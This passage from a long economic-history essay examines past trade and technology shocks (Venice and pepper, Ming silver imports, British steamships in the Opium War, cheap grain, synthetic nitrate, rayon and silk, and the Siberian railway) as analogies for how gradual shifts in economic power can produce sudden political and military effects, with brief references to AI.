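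An invented example shows why trade can recover its volume but not its profits. Suppose the price of a sack of pepper is 100 minus the number of sacks on sale, and each sack costs 20 to deliver. A single seller earns the most by selling 40 sacks at 60, for a profit of 1,600. If a second seller with the same costs arrives, and each chooses the most profitable quantity given what the other is selling, each sells about 27 sacks at about 47. The first seller's sales fall by a third, but its profit falls by more than half, to about 711. If the market later grows by half, the first seller sells 40 sacks again but earns less on each than it did originally. Many merchants competed along the route through Alexandria, so it was never a pure monopoly, but the direction of the effect is the same.

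Venice had paid for eastern goods mainly with silver in the fifteenth century, but in the sixteenth it built up a large new export of fine woollen cloth to the Ottoman Empire. Its output rose from under 2,000 cloths in 1516 to more than 28,000 in 1602. Venice lost the spice trade for good only in the seventeenth century, when, according to Munro, the Dutch and English succeeded where the Portuguese had failed. English merchants took much of the cloth market around the same time. Venice's decline therefore began about a century after the Portuguese opened the sea route to India, the event usually blamed for it. The city had used that century to find a replacement, as Constantinople and the Tang had done.

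### Silver and the end of the Ming

The Ming government collected most of its taxes in silver, though it issued no silver coins and Chinese mines produced little. Merchants traded Chinese silk and porcelain for silver from Japan and, after the Spanish settled Manila in 1571, from Spanish America.

William Atwell argued in a series of articles from 1982 onward that this dependence proved fatal to the Ming dynasty. Around 1640, China lost several sources of silver almost at once. Japan expelled the Portuguese merchants who had carried its silver to China, the Spanish put down a Chinese uprising at Manila with great bloodshed, and Portugal's break with Spain ended trade between Manila and the Portuguese port of Macau. According to Atwell, silver then became scarce and rose in value against other goods. A farmer who owed a fixed weight of silver had to sell more grain or cloth to get it. Many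 could not pay, the treasury ran short, and unpaid soldiers deserted to the rebels.

Von Glahn (1996) argues in *Myth and Reality of China's Seventeenth-Century Monetary Crisis* that this theory has a weak basis in both economics and evidence. He estimates that China imported the following amounts of silver.

| Years | Silver imports, tons a year |
|---|---|
| 1626–1635 | 70 |
| 1636–1640 | 115 |
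| 1641–1645 | 50 |

The fall looks steep only because imports were exceptionally high in the late 1630s. Even if 115 tons a year was normal, the shortfall over the last five years was 325 tons, or 4.3% of the roughly 7,500 tons that China had imported in the previous century. China still imported 250 tons in those five years, so its total stock of silver probably kept growing.

Prices do not fit Atwell's account very well either. If silver had been scarce, goods should have become cheaper in silver, yet the price of rice soared between 1638 and 1642. Silver should also have gained value against gold, but it lost value throughout the first half of the century and reached its lowest point as the dynasty fell.

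Famine could have raised rice prices even while silver was short, so rice prices alone cannot show whether there was a shortage. Cotton prices did fall in those years, as Atwell's theory predicts, but they recovered by the end of the decade, and silk prices held steady. Comparing new imports with the total stock of silver could also understate the importance of imports. Silver buried under a landlord's floor could not pay soldiers, so if much of the old stock was lying idle, trade and taxes depended more heavily on new silver.

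Higher estimates of the trade do not support the theory either. The economist Andre Gunder Frank, who thought von Glahn's import figures too low, also denied that China had a general crisis in the seventeenth century. Li Longsheng calculated imports from ship traffic and the value of Chinese exports, and got much larger amounts. In Li's series, silver from Japan stayed plentiful until 1641 and then fell by a third, while silver from Manila dropped sharply only in 1643. By then rebel armies had been fighting the government for more than a decade. Li and von Glahn both think that the fall in silver imports was mostly a result of the crisis rather than its cause, because rebellion and epidemics had disrupted the economy that produced the silk and bought the silver.

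The government's demands for silver were much larger than the fall in imports. The drop of 65 tons a year equals about 1.7 million taels (a Chinese unit of about 37 grams). The Ming had been fighting the Manchus in the northeast since 1618, and later fought the rebels as well. By 1639 the court had added three war surcharges to the land tax. These came to more than 15 million taels a year, about nine times the fall in imports, though the court never collected the full amount.

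It did so during one of the worst droughts in Chinese history. The rains failed in the northwest in the late 1620s and over much of north China from 1637, and epidemics followed. China had perhaps 192 million people in 1630, and by a rough estimate war, hunger and disease killed a fifth of them. In 1629 the court began closing stations of the imperial courier service to save money. One of the men who lost his job was Li Zicheng, who later led the rebel army that took Beijing in April 1644. The Manchus drove him out within weeks and founded the Qing dynasty.

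The Qing survived a longer silver shortage than the one in the last Ming years. Japan restricted silver exports from 1668, and the Qing banned maritime trade between 1661 and 1683. In 1672–1683, shipments averaged 23 tons a year from Japan and roughly 3 tons from Manila, together about half the level of the last Ming years. Some Qing officials blamed the ban for a long slump in prices, though the slump had begun around 1655, when imports were still rising. The dynasty still won a civil war against three of its most powerful generals in 1673–1681. Evidently, a government that was otherwise in working order could manage with little foreign silver. The drop in imports may have done some extra damage to the late Ming, but drought, war and taxation account for most of the dynasty's fall.

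### Seventy years of industrial growth

The Industrial Revolution changed the balance of power between Britain and China. James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, and in 1784 Henry Cort patented a way of making wrought iron with coal instead of charcoal. British furnaces produced about 68,000 tons of pig iron in 1788 and 1.4 million tons in 1840, growth of about 6% a year. Total output per person grew far more slowly, probably by less than 1% a year until the 1830s, because most people still worked in trades that did not use the new machines.

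The best-known estimates of world manufacturing come from the economic historian Paul Bairoch. They include handicrafts as well as factory goods.

| Year | Britain's share of world manufacturing | China's share | Output per head, Britain (1900 = 100) | Output per head, China (Britain in 1900 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1750 | 1.9% | 32.8% | 10 | 8 |
| 1800 | 4.3% | 33.3% | 16 | 6 |
| 1830 | 9.5% | 29.8% | 25 | 6 |
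| 1860 | 19.9% | 19.7% | 64 | 4 |

China manufactured about seventeen times as much as Britain in 1750 and three times as much in 1830, so the ratio fell by roughly 2% a year. Britain drew level only around 1860, two decades after it had won the First Opium War. In Angus Maddison's estimates of GDP, China was even further ahead, with about a third of world output in 1820 against a twentieth for Britain, and still about 17% against 9% in 1870.

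These figures are much less certain than their decimal places suggest. Maddison assumed that Chinese output per head stayed the same for centuries before 1820, so changes in his totals for China reflect only estimates of its population. Bairoch had to guess how much cloth and how many tools hundreds of millions of villagers made at home. More recent work starts from records of farmland, crop yields and industry, but it also has gaps. In *China's GDP*, Solar found that one such set of estimates gave the government far too large a share of the Ming economy. The corrected estimates, in *China, Europe, and the Great Divergence*, are slightly lower for China and still have wide margins of error, which the researchers call subjective.

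On these newer estimates, Chinese output per head was about a fifth of Britain's by the mid-nineteenth century. China had some fifteen times as many people, so its total output would have been about three times as large. Economic historians disagree about when the gap per head opened. Some date it to before 1750, while others think the richest parts of China kept up with the richest parts of Europe until about 1800. Even if the later date is right, Britain had been pulling ahead for about forty years when the war began.

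These GDP totals don't measure the ability to put a heavy gun on a Chinese river, because they count homespun cloth the same as a marine engine of equal value. Britain, whose rise some writers now use as a model for AI, could make new kinds of goods long before its total output rose relative to China's.

### Steamships on the rivers

Opium from British India was the immediate cause of the war. In 1839 the imperial commissioner Lin Zexu confiscated and destroyed about 20,000 chests of it at Canton, and Britain sent an expedition the next year to demand compensation and better terms of trade. The British government survived a vote of censure over the expedition by only nine votes.

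British warships already outclassed Chinese ones at sea. In November 1839 two small British sailing warships badly beat 29 war junks near Canton. But China's government did not depend on the sea, because Beijing lay inland and got much of its food by the Grand Canal, which connects the Yangtze valley with the north. A large sailing warship needed about twenty feet of water and a fair wind, so it could shell the coast but could not easily sail up a winding river against the current.

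Steam engines let ships travel against wind and current, and iron hulls helped them travel in shallow water. An iron hull weighs less than a wooden one of the same strength, so it floats higher with the same engine and guns on board. But iron also makes a ship's compass less accurate, and the astronomer George Airy didn't work out a practical correction until 1838.

The East India Company's Secret Committee ordered an iron steamer, the *Nemesis*, from the shipbuilder John Laird. Royal Museums Greenwich describes it as the first fully iron warship, built by Laird as an experiment. It could float in six feet of water, according to the Hong Kong Review of Books (2017), and reached China in November 1840. It was the first iron steamship to round the Cape. The voyage nearly failed because heavy seas damaged the paddle wheels and cracked the hull, and the crew had to burn African wood when they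 ran out of coal.

In January 1841 the *Nemesis* helped destroy a fleet of junks at Chuenpi, below Canton. Two months later it steamed through shallow back channels behind the city's main defences and wrecked forts where no one had expected an attack. By the end of the war the British had 48 naval vessels on the coast, of which 14 were steamers and only five had iron hulls.

In the decisive campaign of summer 1842, steamers towed Britain's big sailing ships up the Yangtze. In July, British troops took Zhenjiang, where the Grand Canal crosses the river, and cut the capital's main supply of southern grain. The Tang court had also depended on southern grain shipped by canal a thousand years earlier. The emperor's representatives accepted British terms at Nanjing in August. China ceded Hong Kong, opened five ports to foreign trade and agreed to pay 21 million silver dollars.

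Discipline, better muskets and accurate naval guns won most of the fighting in this war, and Britain had possessed those for years. The Victorian Web puts iron and steam at the core of British superiority, which is fair for the river campaign. The British also moved by sea and chose where to attack, while Qing soldiers were scattered across the empire in garrisons, and reinforcements from even a neighbouring province could take a month to arrive on foot. The court could have endured British superiority on the coast, but not once steam enabled the British to reach the canal.

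### From defeat to the Taiping rebellion

Eight years after the treaty, a religious movement in the southern province of Guangxi rose against the dynasty. The Taiping rebels captured Nanjing in 1853 and held it until 1864. At least 20 million people died in the war, mostly of hunger and disease.

Some links with the defeat are quite direct. British patrols drove pirates off the coast and up the rivers into Guangxi. Many porters and boatmen lost their work when the tea and silk they had carried south to Canton went instead to the new treaty port of Shanghai. Neighbouring Guangdong had armed local militias against the British and then disbanded them. The dynasty's southern subjects had also seen it lose to a small foreign force.

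The indemnity China owed after the First Opium War was worth about 15 million taels, roughly a third of the government's regular revenue for one year. Changes in the value of silver were a heavier burden on taxpayers, because farmers earned bronze coins but owed their taxes in silver. China began to export more silver than it imported in 1827, twelve years before the war, and opium explains at most half of the outflow over the next three decades. In Suzhou, near Shanghai, the Spanish silver dollar rose from about 850 bronze coins in 1800 to between 1,300 and 1,400 in the 1840s. Part of that rise was a premium merchants paid for a trusted coin that nobody minted any more, but uncoined silver also became more expensive.

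The war made the south more prone to rebellion and the dynasty less able to suppress it, but much of the distress was older. Prices, wages and trade had been depressed since about 1820, and the population had roughly tripled since the late seventeenth century. A large rebellion had broken out in central China in 1796, without any foreign defeat. The Taiping leader, Hong Xiuquan, had the visions that inspired his movement in 1837, after failing the civil service examination.

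The Qing survived as the Tang had, by finding revenue that did not depend on the lost districts. In 1853 an official near the front began taxing goods in transit, and other provinces adopted the tax. It paid for regional armies that eventually defeated the rebels, with some British and French help. The dynasty lasted until 1912, but as under the Tang, the governors who raised the money and troops kept much of the resulting power.

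### How a slow shift becomes a sudden one

The three economic changes became visible at very different speeds. Venetian merchants noticed the Portuguese within a few years because they saw new evidence in ships, cargoes and prices every season. Britain's industrial growth took far longer to notice, and the Qing court could not learn from market prices how well its forts would stand up to steamers, so it had to find out by fighting.

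The change was partly as sudden as it seemed. Engines, iron and navigation improved a little each year, but this made no difference on China's rivers until one ship was good enough in all three respects to get upstream. After that, ships could reach every town on deep enough water. Gradual improvement can produce a jump in military power when success depends on crossing a threshold.

Mistaken beliefs also made the change seem sudden. Chinese officials had some warning, since the Burmese had met a British steamer on the Irrawaddy in the war of 1824–1826 and a steamer had reached the waters near Canton in 1830. Lin Zexu bought a Western merchant ship to defend Canton, and by 1842 Chinese workshops had built paddle-wheel boats, but men on treadmills turned the wheels because nobody there could make the engines. Lin knew that the foreign ships were good, but he badly misjudged what they and the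 troops could do together. He had assured the emperor that British soldiers, with their tightly wrapped legs, would be helpless on land.

A hidden shift in power creates a different danger from one that everyone can see. Suppose Britain's chances of winning a war against China rose by 40 percentage points over seventy years. That is just over half a point a year, so no single year would meet Powell's condition for preventive war unless the losses from fighting were close to zero. A Qing government that foresaw the whole rise might still have wanted to act early, but the actual government recognized it only after its good odds had gone, so at no point did a preventive war make sense. It took a hard line over opium that a better informed government might have softened, and Britain, the rising state, attacked.

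The Chinese court was slow to learn from its defeat. Many officials blamed cowardly commanders or Chinese traitors, and the court built no modern arsenals or steam fleet in the 1840s or 1850s. Britain and France fought a second war against China from 1856, and in October 1860 their troops entered Beijing and burned the emperor's summer palace. Leading officials started building arsenals and shipyards on Western lines only after that. The Japanese government reacted sooner. It had learned about the first war from Dutch and Chinese traders at Nagasaki, and in 1842 it withdrew its standing order to fire on any foreign ship that approached the coast.

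## Regions ruined by cheaper substitutes: grain, nitrate and silk, 1870 to 1932

From about 1870, railways and steamships cut the cost of freight, and American grain reached Europe at prices that many European farmers could not match. Chemical substitutes later had similar effects. German companies began making nitrogen fertiliser from air, which eventually ruined the nitrate mines of northern Chile. Rayon, an artificial fibre made from wood pulp, competed with the silk that about two-fifths of Japan's farm families relied on for cash.

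The owners of these farms and mines kept them but earned much less, whereas the Vandals had taken Roman Africa by force. European governments got through the fall in grain prices without a revolution. Chile had a series of coups between 1924 and 1932, and the Japanese army seized Manchuria in 1931, while silk prices were collapsing. The Great Depression struck during the same period, so it is unclear how much the new substitutes contributed to either crisis.

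### The price of American wheat

In 1868, sending a quarter of wheat (about 220 kilograms) from Chicago to New York by lake and rail cost 6 shillings and 11 pence, and shipping it on to Liverpool by steamer cost another 4 shillings and 7½ pence. By 1902 the inland stage cost 1 shilling and 11 pence and the ocean stage 11½ pence, according to British Board of Trade figures cited by Findlay and O'Rourke. The whole journey had become 75% cheaper. Ocean freight fell by a larger percentage, but the inland stage accounted for 60 of the 104 pence saved.

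Wheat cost 57.6% more in Liverpool than in Chicago in 1870, 17.8% more in 1895 and 15.6% more in 1913. For British farmers, this meant a long fall in the price of their wheat, from about 55 shillings a quarter in the early 1870s to less than 23 in 1894.

Transport was only part of the cause. Sharp's *Pushing Wheat* found that the growth of American harvests explained nearly all of the increase in British imports of American wheat between 1838 and 1913. Those harvests grew independently of the cost of crossing the Atlantic, as settlers ploughed new land and used better machines and new varieties of wheat. Railways still mattered, since few farmers would have grown wheat on the prairie without a way to get it out. American shipments to Britain had grown at a fairly steady percentage rate since the 1830s, and the "grain invasion" of the 1870s was the point at which they became large enough to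 cause harm.

Landowners lost the most, because they could not move their land. Real rents in Britain fell by more than half between 1870 and 1913, and Findlay and O'Rourke attribute almost all of the fall to foreign competition. *The European Grain Invasion, 1870–1913* (O'Rourke 1997) found that cheap grain reduced rents throughout Europe by different amounts, and that tariffs raised them again. Cheap grain raised real wages in Britain, because most workers bought bread and few grew wheat. Real wages fell elsewhere, because many more people worked on farms and had to look for other jobs when farming declined.

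### Free trade in Britain, tariffs in Germany

Britain let in foreign grain freely, and by 1901 the Americas and other new producers supplied 95% of its imported wheat, up from 43% in 1871. Heblich, Redding and Zylberberg (2024), in *The Distributional Consequences of Trade*, used records from more than 10,000 parishes in England and Wales to compare places suited to wheat with places suited to grass. The two groups had followed the same trends in the first half of the nineteenth century. By 1901 the wheat parishes had lost 18% of their population and 24% of their property values relative to the grass parishes. Farmers turned arable land into pasture, and labourers left for the towns.

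Politics were less calm in Ireland, then part of the United Kingdom. In 1879, bad harvests and falling farm prices left many tenants unable to pay their rent, and they began a campaign of rent strikes, boycotts and some violence known as the Land War. In 1881, Parliament gave them courts to set fair rents. Tenants and landlords were fighting over who should bear the loss, and neither could control the price of wheat or butter.

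Germany chose protection, and the Reichstag passed a tariff on iron, grain and other goods on 12 July 1879. Deutschlandmuseum's *No more free trade* traces the lobbying for it to the crash of 1873 and to cheap imports. The government raised the grain duties in 1885 and again in 1887, to about 33% of the price of wheat and 47% of the price of rye. Historians call the coalition behind the tariff the marriage of iron and rye. Heavy industry wanted protection from British iron, and the Junkers, the noble landowners of eastern Prussia, wanted it for their grain.

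The economist Alexander Gerschenkron made this coalition famous in *Bread and Democracy in Germany* (1943). *Junkers, Grain, and War* (St John, 2021) summarises his argument that world competition put the Junkers' rye farms under pressure from the 1870s and that the state responded with tariffs. Gerschenkron thought the tariffs preserved a class that was hostile to democracy and later helped bring down the Weimar Republic.

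Zussman (2002), in *The Rise of German Protectionism in The 1870s*, offers another explanation for the tariff: the huge indemnity that France paid after losing the war of 1870–1871, which badly unbalanced the German economy. The timing gives this some support, because Germany still imported almost no American grain in the early 1880s, though Russian grain was already arriving. But farmers also mattered. The liberal parties lost their majority in the 1878 election, and Lehmann-Hasemeyer (2010), in *The German Elections in the 1870s*, found that the change came from farm voters who switched parties. Bismarck had called that election after two attempts to kill the emperor, so trade was not voters' only concern.

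The later and much larger wave of American grain is a better test of whether the losers turned to extremists. In *Trade Shocks, Labor Markets and Elections in the First Globalization*, Bräuer, Hungerland and Kersting (2021) calculated how much competition each Prussian county faced from the United States and Argentina, based on the crops it grew. They used the same two countries' sales to Italy to separate the growth of American farming from changes inside Germany. For each additional 15 marks of imports per worker, employment grew about half a percentage point a year more slowly, compared with an average of 2%. But income per head did not measurably fall, and neither the conservatives nor the radical right gained votes.

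The explanation is that people left for factory jobs in Berlin, Westphalia and the Rhineland, which a farm labourer could learn quickly. Bräuer and colleagues estimate that Prussians moved at four times the rate of Americans hit by Chinese imports a century later. Bräuer and Kersting add in *Labour Mobility Mitigating Trade Shocks* that some rural areas turned to livestock.

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that ruined farmers radicalised German politics, but they don't refute Gerschenkron. The study compares counties with one another, so it could not detect an effect that was the same everywhere, such as a national party adopting the farmers' cause. American competition was also mostly in wheat, fodder and oil crops, while the Junkers' main grain was rye. A few thousand landowners with seats in the Prussian upper house and friends at court did not need many votes to influence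 policy. When the chancellor Leo von Caprivi cut the grain duties in the early 1890s, these landowners founded the Agrarian League, which combined demands for protection with antisemitism and soon had about 200,000 members.

### How Denmark adapted

Danish farmers had exported grain, so they had as much reason as the Germans to fear American wheat. They responded by buying it to feed their cows and pigs. In the late 1870s Denmark supplied about 15% of Britain's imported butter and less than 1% of its imported bacon. By the early twentieth century it supplied over 40% of the butter and nearly half of the bacon. Butter exports alone were worth about 9% of Danish national income in 1900.

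Better methods explain much of this. A mechanical centrifuge separated cream from milk more thoroughly than skimming, but it was too expensive for one small farm. From 1882 farmers formed cooperative creameries to share the machines, and hundreds opened within a decade. Danish farmers also learned to keep cows in milk through the winter, when butter was scarce. *Incentives, Technology and the Shift to Year-Round Dairying* (Henriksen and O'Rourke, 2003) shows that winter prices were no more attractive in Denmark than in Ireland. Yet Irish creameries made only 22% of their butter in the six colder months of 1909, while the seasonal swing in Danish exports had fallen by more than half since 1881. Good winter prices were evidently not enough to make farmers switch to year-round dairying.

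Denmark had also started early. Its move towards animal products began in the 1850s, two decades before the worst of the grain invasion, according to Henriksen, Lampe and Sharp's *The Strange Birth of Liberal Denmark*. The country already had 747,000 milk cows in 1861. Big estates had worked out how to make good butter, and smaller farmers could copy them.

Denmark let grain in free but kept a high tariff on cheese, so its trade was less free than its reputation suggests. Making butter leaves a lot of skimmed milk, which Danish dairies turned into a hard cheese so unpleasant that foreigners would not buy it. Danes ate it because the tariff kept out cheap foreign cheese. For many dairies this hidden subsidy was worth more than their entire profit. Denmark therefore adapted through cheap imports, protection and cooperation, and it had about thirty years to do so.

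### Nitrate and the Chilean state

Chile's shock came later and hit the government directly. Sodium nitrate, or saltpetre, is a fertiliser and a raw material for explosives. Its only large natural deposits are in the Atacama Desert, which Chile took from Peru and Bolivia in the War of the Pacific of 1879–1883. In the 1890s Chile supplied almost four-fifths of the nitrogen used worldwide, according to 1914-1918-online's *Nitrate Production in Latin America*.

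Chile could tax nitrate exports and make foreigners pay part of the bill because buyers had no other source. The duty was easy to collect at a few ports and soon brought in about half of all government revenue, so Chile's rich saw little need to pay taxes themselves. *The Politics of Direct Taxation in Chile, 1870s–1890s* describes how the state collected new direct taxes in the early 1880s, then abolished them or handed them to local government by the mid-1890s. Chile had acquired a rich province and given up other sources of revenue, which left it dependent on that province, roughly as the western Roman government had depended on Africa before losing it.

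The substitute came from Germany, where the chemist Fritz Haber found a way to make ammonia by combining nitrogen from the air with hydrogen. Carl Bosch, an engineer at the chemical company BASF, turned this into an industrial process that used high pressure, heat and an iron catalyst. The first plant opened at Oppau in 1913. Wilhelm Ostwald developed a second process, which converted ammonia into nitric acid for explosives. When the British navy cut Germany off from Chilean nitrate in the First World War, these factories let it keep making munitions. Bastias Saavedra notes that some historians think Germany would otherwise have run out of munitions by 1915.

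Other countries built similar factories after the war. By the late 1920s Chile's share of the world's nitrogen had fallen to about a quarter, but the market had grown so much that Chile still exported nearly 3 million tons of nitrate a year, slightly more than in 1913. The high exports hid the loss of its monopoly, much as the revival of Venice's pepper trade had hidden a loss of profit. The Guggenheims, an American mining family, introduced a cheaper way to refine low-grade ore, which slowed the decline but did not stop it.

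The export duty made matters worse because it was fixed at about 12 dollars a ton, so it took a larger share of the price as the price fell. At 45 dollars a ton, a producer had 33 dollars left to cover its costs, and at 25 dollars it had only 13. *Nitrate Export Collapse and the Great Depression* (2003) finds that the tax could not adapt over half a century, though it accepts that governments could hardly have predicted how long the monopoly would last. *Export Tariff, Welfare and Public Finance* suggests that nobody reformed the tax because officials whose treasury depends on one tax may resist changes to it, even when the monopoly behind it is disappearing.

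In 1928 German producers began to sell what Rodriguez Morales (2026), in *From Boom to Bust*, calls a perfect synthetic substitute for natural nitrate. From 1931 the Depression completed the collapse of Chile's nitrate industry. Prices fell by more than 90% and over 200 nitrate works closed. Nitrate still provided about a quarter of Chilean government revenue in the late 1920s, but almost none by 1932.

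### Chile's coups, 1924 to 1932

Chile had been one of the most stable countries in South America. In September 1924 a group of young officers, whose own pay was months late, rattled their swords in the Senate gallery while senators debated a salary for members of Congress. The president, Arturo Alessandri, soon left the country, and a second coup in January 1925 brought him back. Colonel Carlos Ibáñez then became the strongest figure in politics and ruled as president from 1927.

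Synthetic nitrogen had little to do with Chile's coup of 1924. Nitrate exports had collapsed from about 2.8 million tons in 1920 to 1.2 million in 1921, mostly because European buyers had large stocks and little money after the war. By 1924 exports had recovered to more than 2.3 million tons, but Chile still had the debt from the bad years and a Congress that had blocked Alessandri's reforms for most of his term. The slump exposed how much the state depended on one product, but any fall in demand would have done the same.

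The second round of crises began in July 1931. Ibáñez had paid for public works with loans from New York, but the lending stopped in 1930, and the value of Chile's exports fell by more than 80% between 1929 and 1932. Chile stopped paying its foreign debts, crowds filled the streets of Santiago, and Ibáñez resigned. Sailors mutinied that September. In June 1932 officers proclaimed a socialist republic. Its first leaders held power for twelve days, and several more governments followed before Alessandri won an election in October.

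Copper, Chile's other major export, helps separate the effects of the Depression from those of synthetic nitrogen, because copper had no synthetic substitute. Copper output fell by about two-thirds between 1929 and 1932, so the Depression alone could wreck a Chilean export industry and probably could have brought down Ibáñez. But by 1937 copper output was well above its 1929 level, while nitrate output was still less than half of its 1929 level. This suggests that nitrate collapsed so suddenly because of the Depression, but that competition from synthetic nitrogen kept the nitrate towns from ever recovering. Chilean politics settled down anyway. Alessandri served his full term to 1938, with copper and new taxes replacing the lost revenue.

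### American stockings and Japanese silk

Raw silk was Japan's largest export in 1929, worth more than a third of the total. More than nine-tenths of the silk went to the United States, mostly for stockings and dresses. Farm families grew mulberry bushes, often on slopes too poor for rice, and fed the leaves to silkworms. They sold the cocoons to mills where young women from the same villages unwound the thread.

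American importers paid an average of about $4.90 a pound for raw silk in 1929, $2.40 in 1931 and $1.50 in 1932. Much of the drop in 1932 came from the exchange rate, since the yen lost more than half its value after Japan left the gold standard in December 1931. But in yen, the currency that mattered to a farmer in Nagano, the price had already fallen by more than half between 1929 and 1931.

The Depression caused most of the very steep fall in silk prices. Americans who were losing their jobs and savings bought fewer silk dresses, and American silk imports fell by about a sixth by weight in 1930. Japanese farmers produced slightly more cocoons than the year before, because they had already planted their mulberry bushes and families that needed cash could hardly stop when the price fell. The Japanese government added to the problem in January 1930, when the finance minister Inoue Junnosuke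 returned the yen to the gold standard at its old, high rate, which made Japanese goods more expensive abroad.

Rayon replaced silk more slowly. American factories made about 10 million pounds of rayon in 1920 and 120 million in 1929, by which time it cost roughly a quarter as much as silk. Yet American silk imports nearly tripled over the same decade. Rayon had taken the market for linings and cheap dresses, but silk kept the market for fine stockings until nylon began to take it in 1940. Rayon's main effect came after 1929, when shoppers who could no longer afford silk could buy rayon instead, and many never went back to silk.

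Farmers could not fall back on rice, because a record harvest in 1930 pushed down its price and the 1931 harvest failed in the north. In official surveys, the average income of farm households fell by about half between 1929 and 1931. Disputes between landlords and tenants rose from about 2,400 to 3,400 a year. Some families in the north sold their daughters into brothels. Migration out of the countryside had saved rural Prussia, but here the mills dismissed their workers and sent them home to villages that could not feed them.

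### Did the silk collapse lead to Manchuria?

On 18 September 1931, officers of Japan's Kwantung Army blew up a short piece of the Japanese-owned railway that the army guarded in southern Manchuria. They blamed Chinese soldiers and attacked. By February 1932 the army held all the main cities of Manchuria, a Chinese region about three times the size of Japan.

The rural crisis was linked both to events in Manchuria and to the assassinations that followed in Japan. Many of the soldiers came from Japan's poor northeast, whose Sendai division was on duty in Manchuria that year. Army speakers had toured the countryside telling farmers they could find land and work in Manchuria. In February 1932 a young man from a rural district north of Tokyo shot Inoue and gave the misery of the villages as a reason. Members of a farming commune joined the naval officers and cadets who killed the prime minister,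 Inukai Tsuyoshi, that May.

The plan to seize Manchuria, however, predated the collapse in silk prices. Officers of the same army had murdered the Manchurian warlord Zhang Zuolin in June 1928, hoping to provoke a takeover. Ishiwara Kanji, the staff officer who designed the 1931 attack, was already drafting plans in the summer of 1929, when silk still sold well. He expected a great war with the United States and wanted Manchuria's coal and iron for it. The Chinese Nationalists were uniting their country and building railways to compete with Japan's, and the Soviet Union was rearming. A Japanese officer could reasonably conclude that seizing Manchuria would be harder in five years, which is the usual motive for preventive war and does not depend on silk prices.

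China's silk districts, around Shanghai and Canton, suffered a similar collapse in the same years, but the Chinese government did not attack another country. Japan, unlike China, had an army abroad whose officers could start a war without asking the cabinet.

Hardship probably mattered more to what happened next. The prime minister, Wakatsuki Reijirō, wanted to limit the fighting, but Britain left the gold standard three days after the explosion, and his cabinet spent the autumn defending the yen. Newspapers and crowds cheered the army, and the government fell in December without having stopped it. In better times a stronger cabinet might have recalled the officers, though the cabinet of 1928, before the slump, had failed to punish Zhang's killers properly. The silk collapse made it easier for the army to keep Manchuria, but there is little evidence that it caused the attack. The conquest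 did not raise silk prices, and it left Japan still dependent on American oil, which an embargo cut off in 1941.

### Speed, dependence and somewhere to go

| Product | Fall in price | Dependence | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| European grain | Almost 60% over about twenty years for British wheat | Heavy in some farming regions | Growing cities, livestock, dairying |
| Chilean nitrate | More than 90% in the bust | About half of state revenue before 1914, a quarter by the late 1920s | Copper, after the Depression |
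| Japanese silk | More than half in two years, in yen | Over a third of exports, two-fifths of farm households | Few until exports revived after 1932 |

The political reaction was mildest where the price fell most slowly. The price of British wheat fell by about 4% a year, which gave farm labourers' children time to grow up and take other work. A Japanese silk-farming family that had already planted mulberry bushes had perhaps two seasons before its money ran out. But the effect of speed is hard to separate from the state of the wider economy. Silk and nitrate prices fell fastest because of a worldwide slump, which also removed the jobs that people might have moved to. A country that depended on call centres or routine programming would face a similar problem if AI replaced that work while other employers were not hiring.

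Most of the disruption stayed within countries or led to trade disputes between them. Italy and France fought a tariff war for about a decade from the late 1880s, and Germany and Russia fought a shorter one in 1893–1894, partly over rye. Some historians, following Eckart Kehr, argue that German landowners voted for a battle fleet they did not want in return for higher grain duties, and so helped to set Germany against both Britain and Russia. Such a bargain is plausible, but the fleet had many other supporters, including the emperor. The war over nitrate began in 1879, half a century before the collapse, when Chile, Peru and Bolivia fought over a desert whose nitrate was becoming more valuable. No one tried to take the desert from Chile when the nitrate lost its value.

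## Railways, oil and the decisions for war in 1904, 1914 and 1941

The Qing court recognised Britain's new strength only after losing to it, so it never had the chance to attack first. In the early twentieth century, however, leaders in Tokyo and Berlin could count a rival's railway lines, warships and army corps, and estimate when the next ones would be ready. Japan attacked Russia in February 1904, before Russia had finished the Trans-Siberian Railway. Germany declared war on Russia in August 1914, about three years before a large Russian army programme was due to end. Japan attacked the United States in December 1941, four months after losing most of its oil supply.

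In all three cases, powerful people in the government argued that their country would be weaker if it waited. Leaders who want a war for other reasons can make the same argument, so a war counts as preventive only if the fear of growing weaker also matches a real change in the balance of power and helps explain why the war began when it did.

### What the Siberian railway could carry

Russian troops occupied Manchuria in 1900, during an anti-foreign uprising in China. Russia promised in 1902 to withdraw them in three stages, but stopped after the first. Japan feared that Russia would next move into Korea, which Japan wanted to control.

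Russia had over a million soldiers, but most were in Europe, some 5,000 miles from Manchuria. Their only way east by land was a single-track railway that Russia had built as cheaply as it could, with light rails and wooden bridges. The line had a gap at Lake Baikal, where an icebreaking ferry carried 27 wagons at a time. The ferry could break ice four feet thick, but the lake sometimes froze to a depth of ten feet, according to *The Circum-Baikal Railroad* by Cloman (1906), who had been an American military attaché with the Russian army. Engineers had been working since 1901 on a line around the southern end of the lake, and its western section alone needed 38 tunnels.

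The ferries on Lake Baikal had already stopped for the winter when the war began. Soldiers left their trains and marched about thirty miles across the ice in a day. Railwaymen laid track on the ice, and horses dragged 65 dismantled locomotives across. Russia finished the line around the lake in late September 1904 and added sidings along the whole route so that more trains could pass one another.

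| Period | Military trains a day in each direction |
|---|---|
| February 1904 | 3 |
| Late October to mid-December 1904 | 9, of which 5 or 6 carried troops |
| Summer 1905 | About 12 |

These figures come from General Alexei Kuropatkin, who was Russia's war minister until he took command in Manchuria. He blamed the railway for his defeats, so he had a reason to give low figures. Cloman put the line's capacity at 14 trains a day by early 1905 and mentioned a Russian claim of 20 by that September.

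The number of soldiers the trains carried is less certain. In January 1904 the railway's managers claimed they could move 75,000 men a month with their equipment, according to The Press' *Capabilities of the Siberian Railway* (1904). This was almost certainly too high. A military train had 25 to 30 wagons, each holding about 40 men, so 75,000 men would have filled 63 to 75 trains. At three trains a day, the army had only about 90 a month for its men, horses, guns, ammunition and food.

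Weapons and Warfare's *On the eve of the Russo–Japanese War, Russian land forces* gives a more believable figure of 40,000 men a month. Kuropatkin wrote that Russia assembled 300,000 men over nine months, which is at most 33,000 a month. By the end of the war in September 1905, Russia had about a million men in the Far East. If the total rose to that level from 300,000 in ten months, the railway was carrying around 70,000 men a month. The two totals may not cover quite the same troops, but the railway seems to have carried about twice as many men a month once it was complete.

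### Japan's decision for war in 1904

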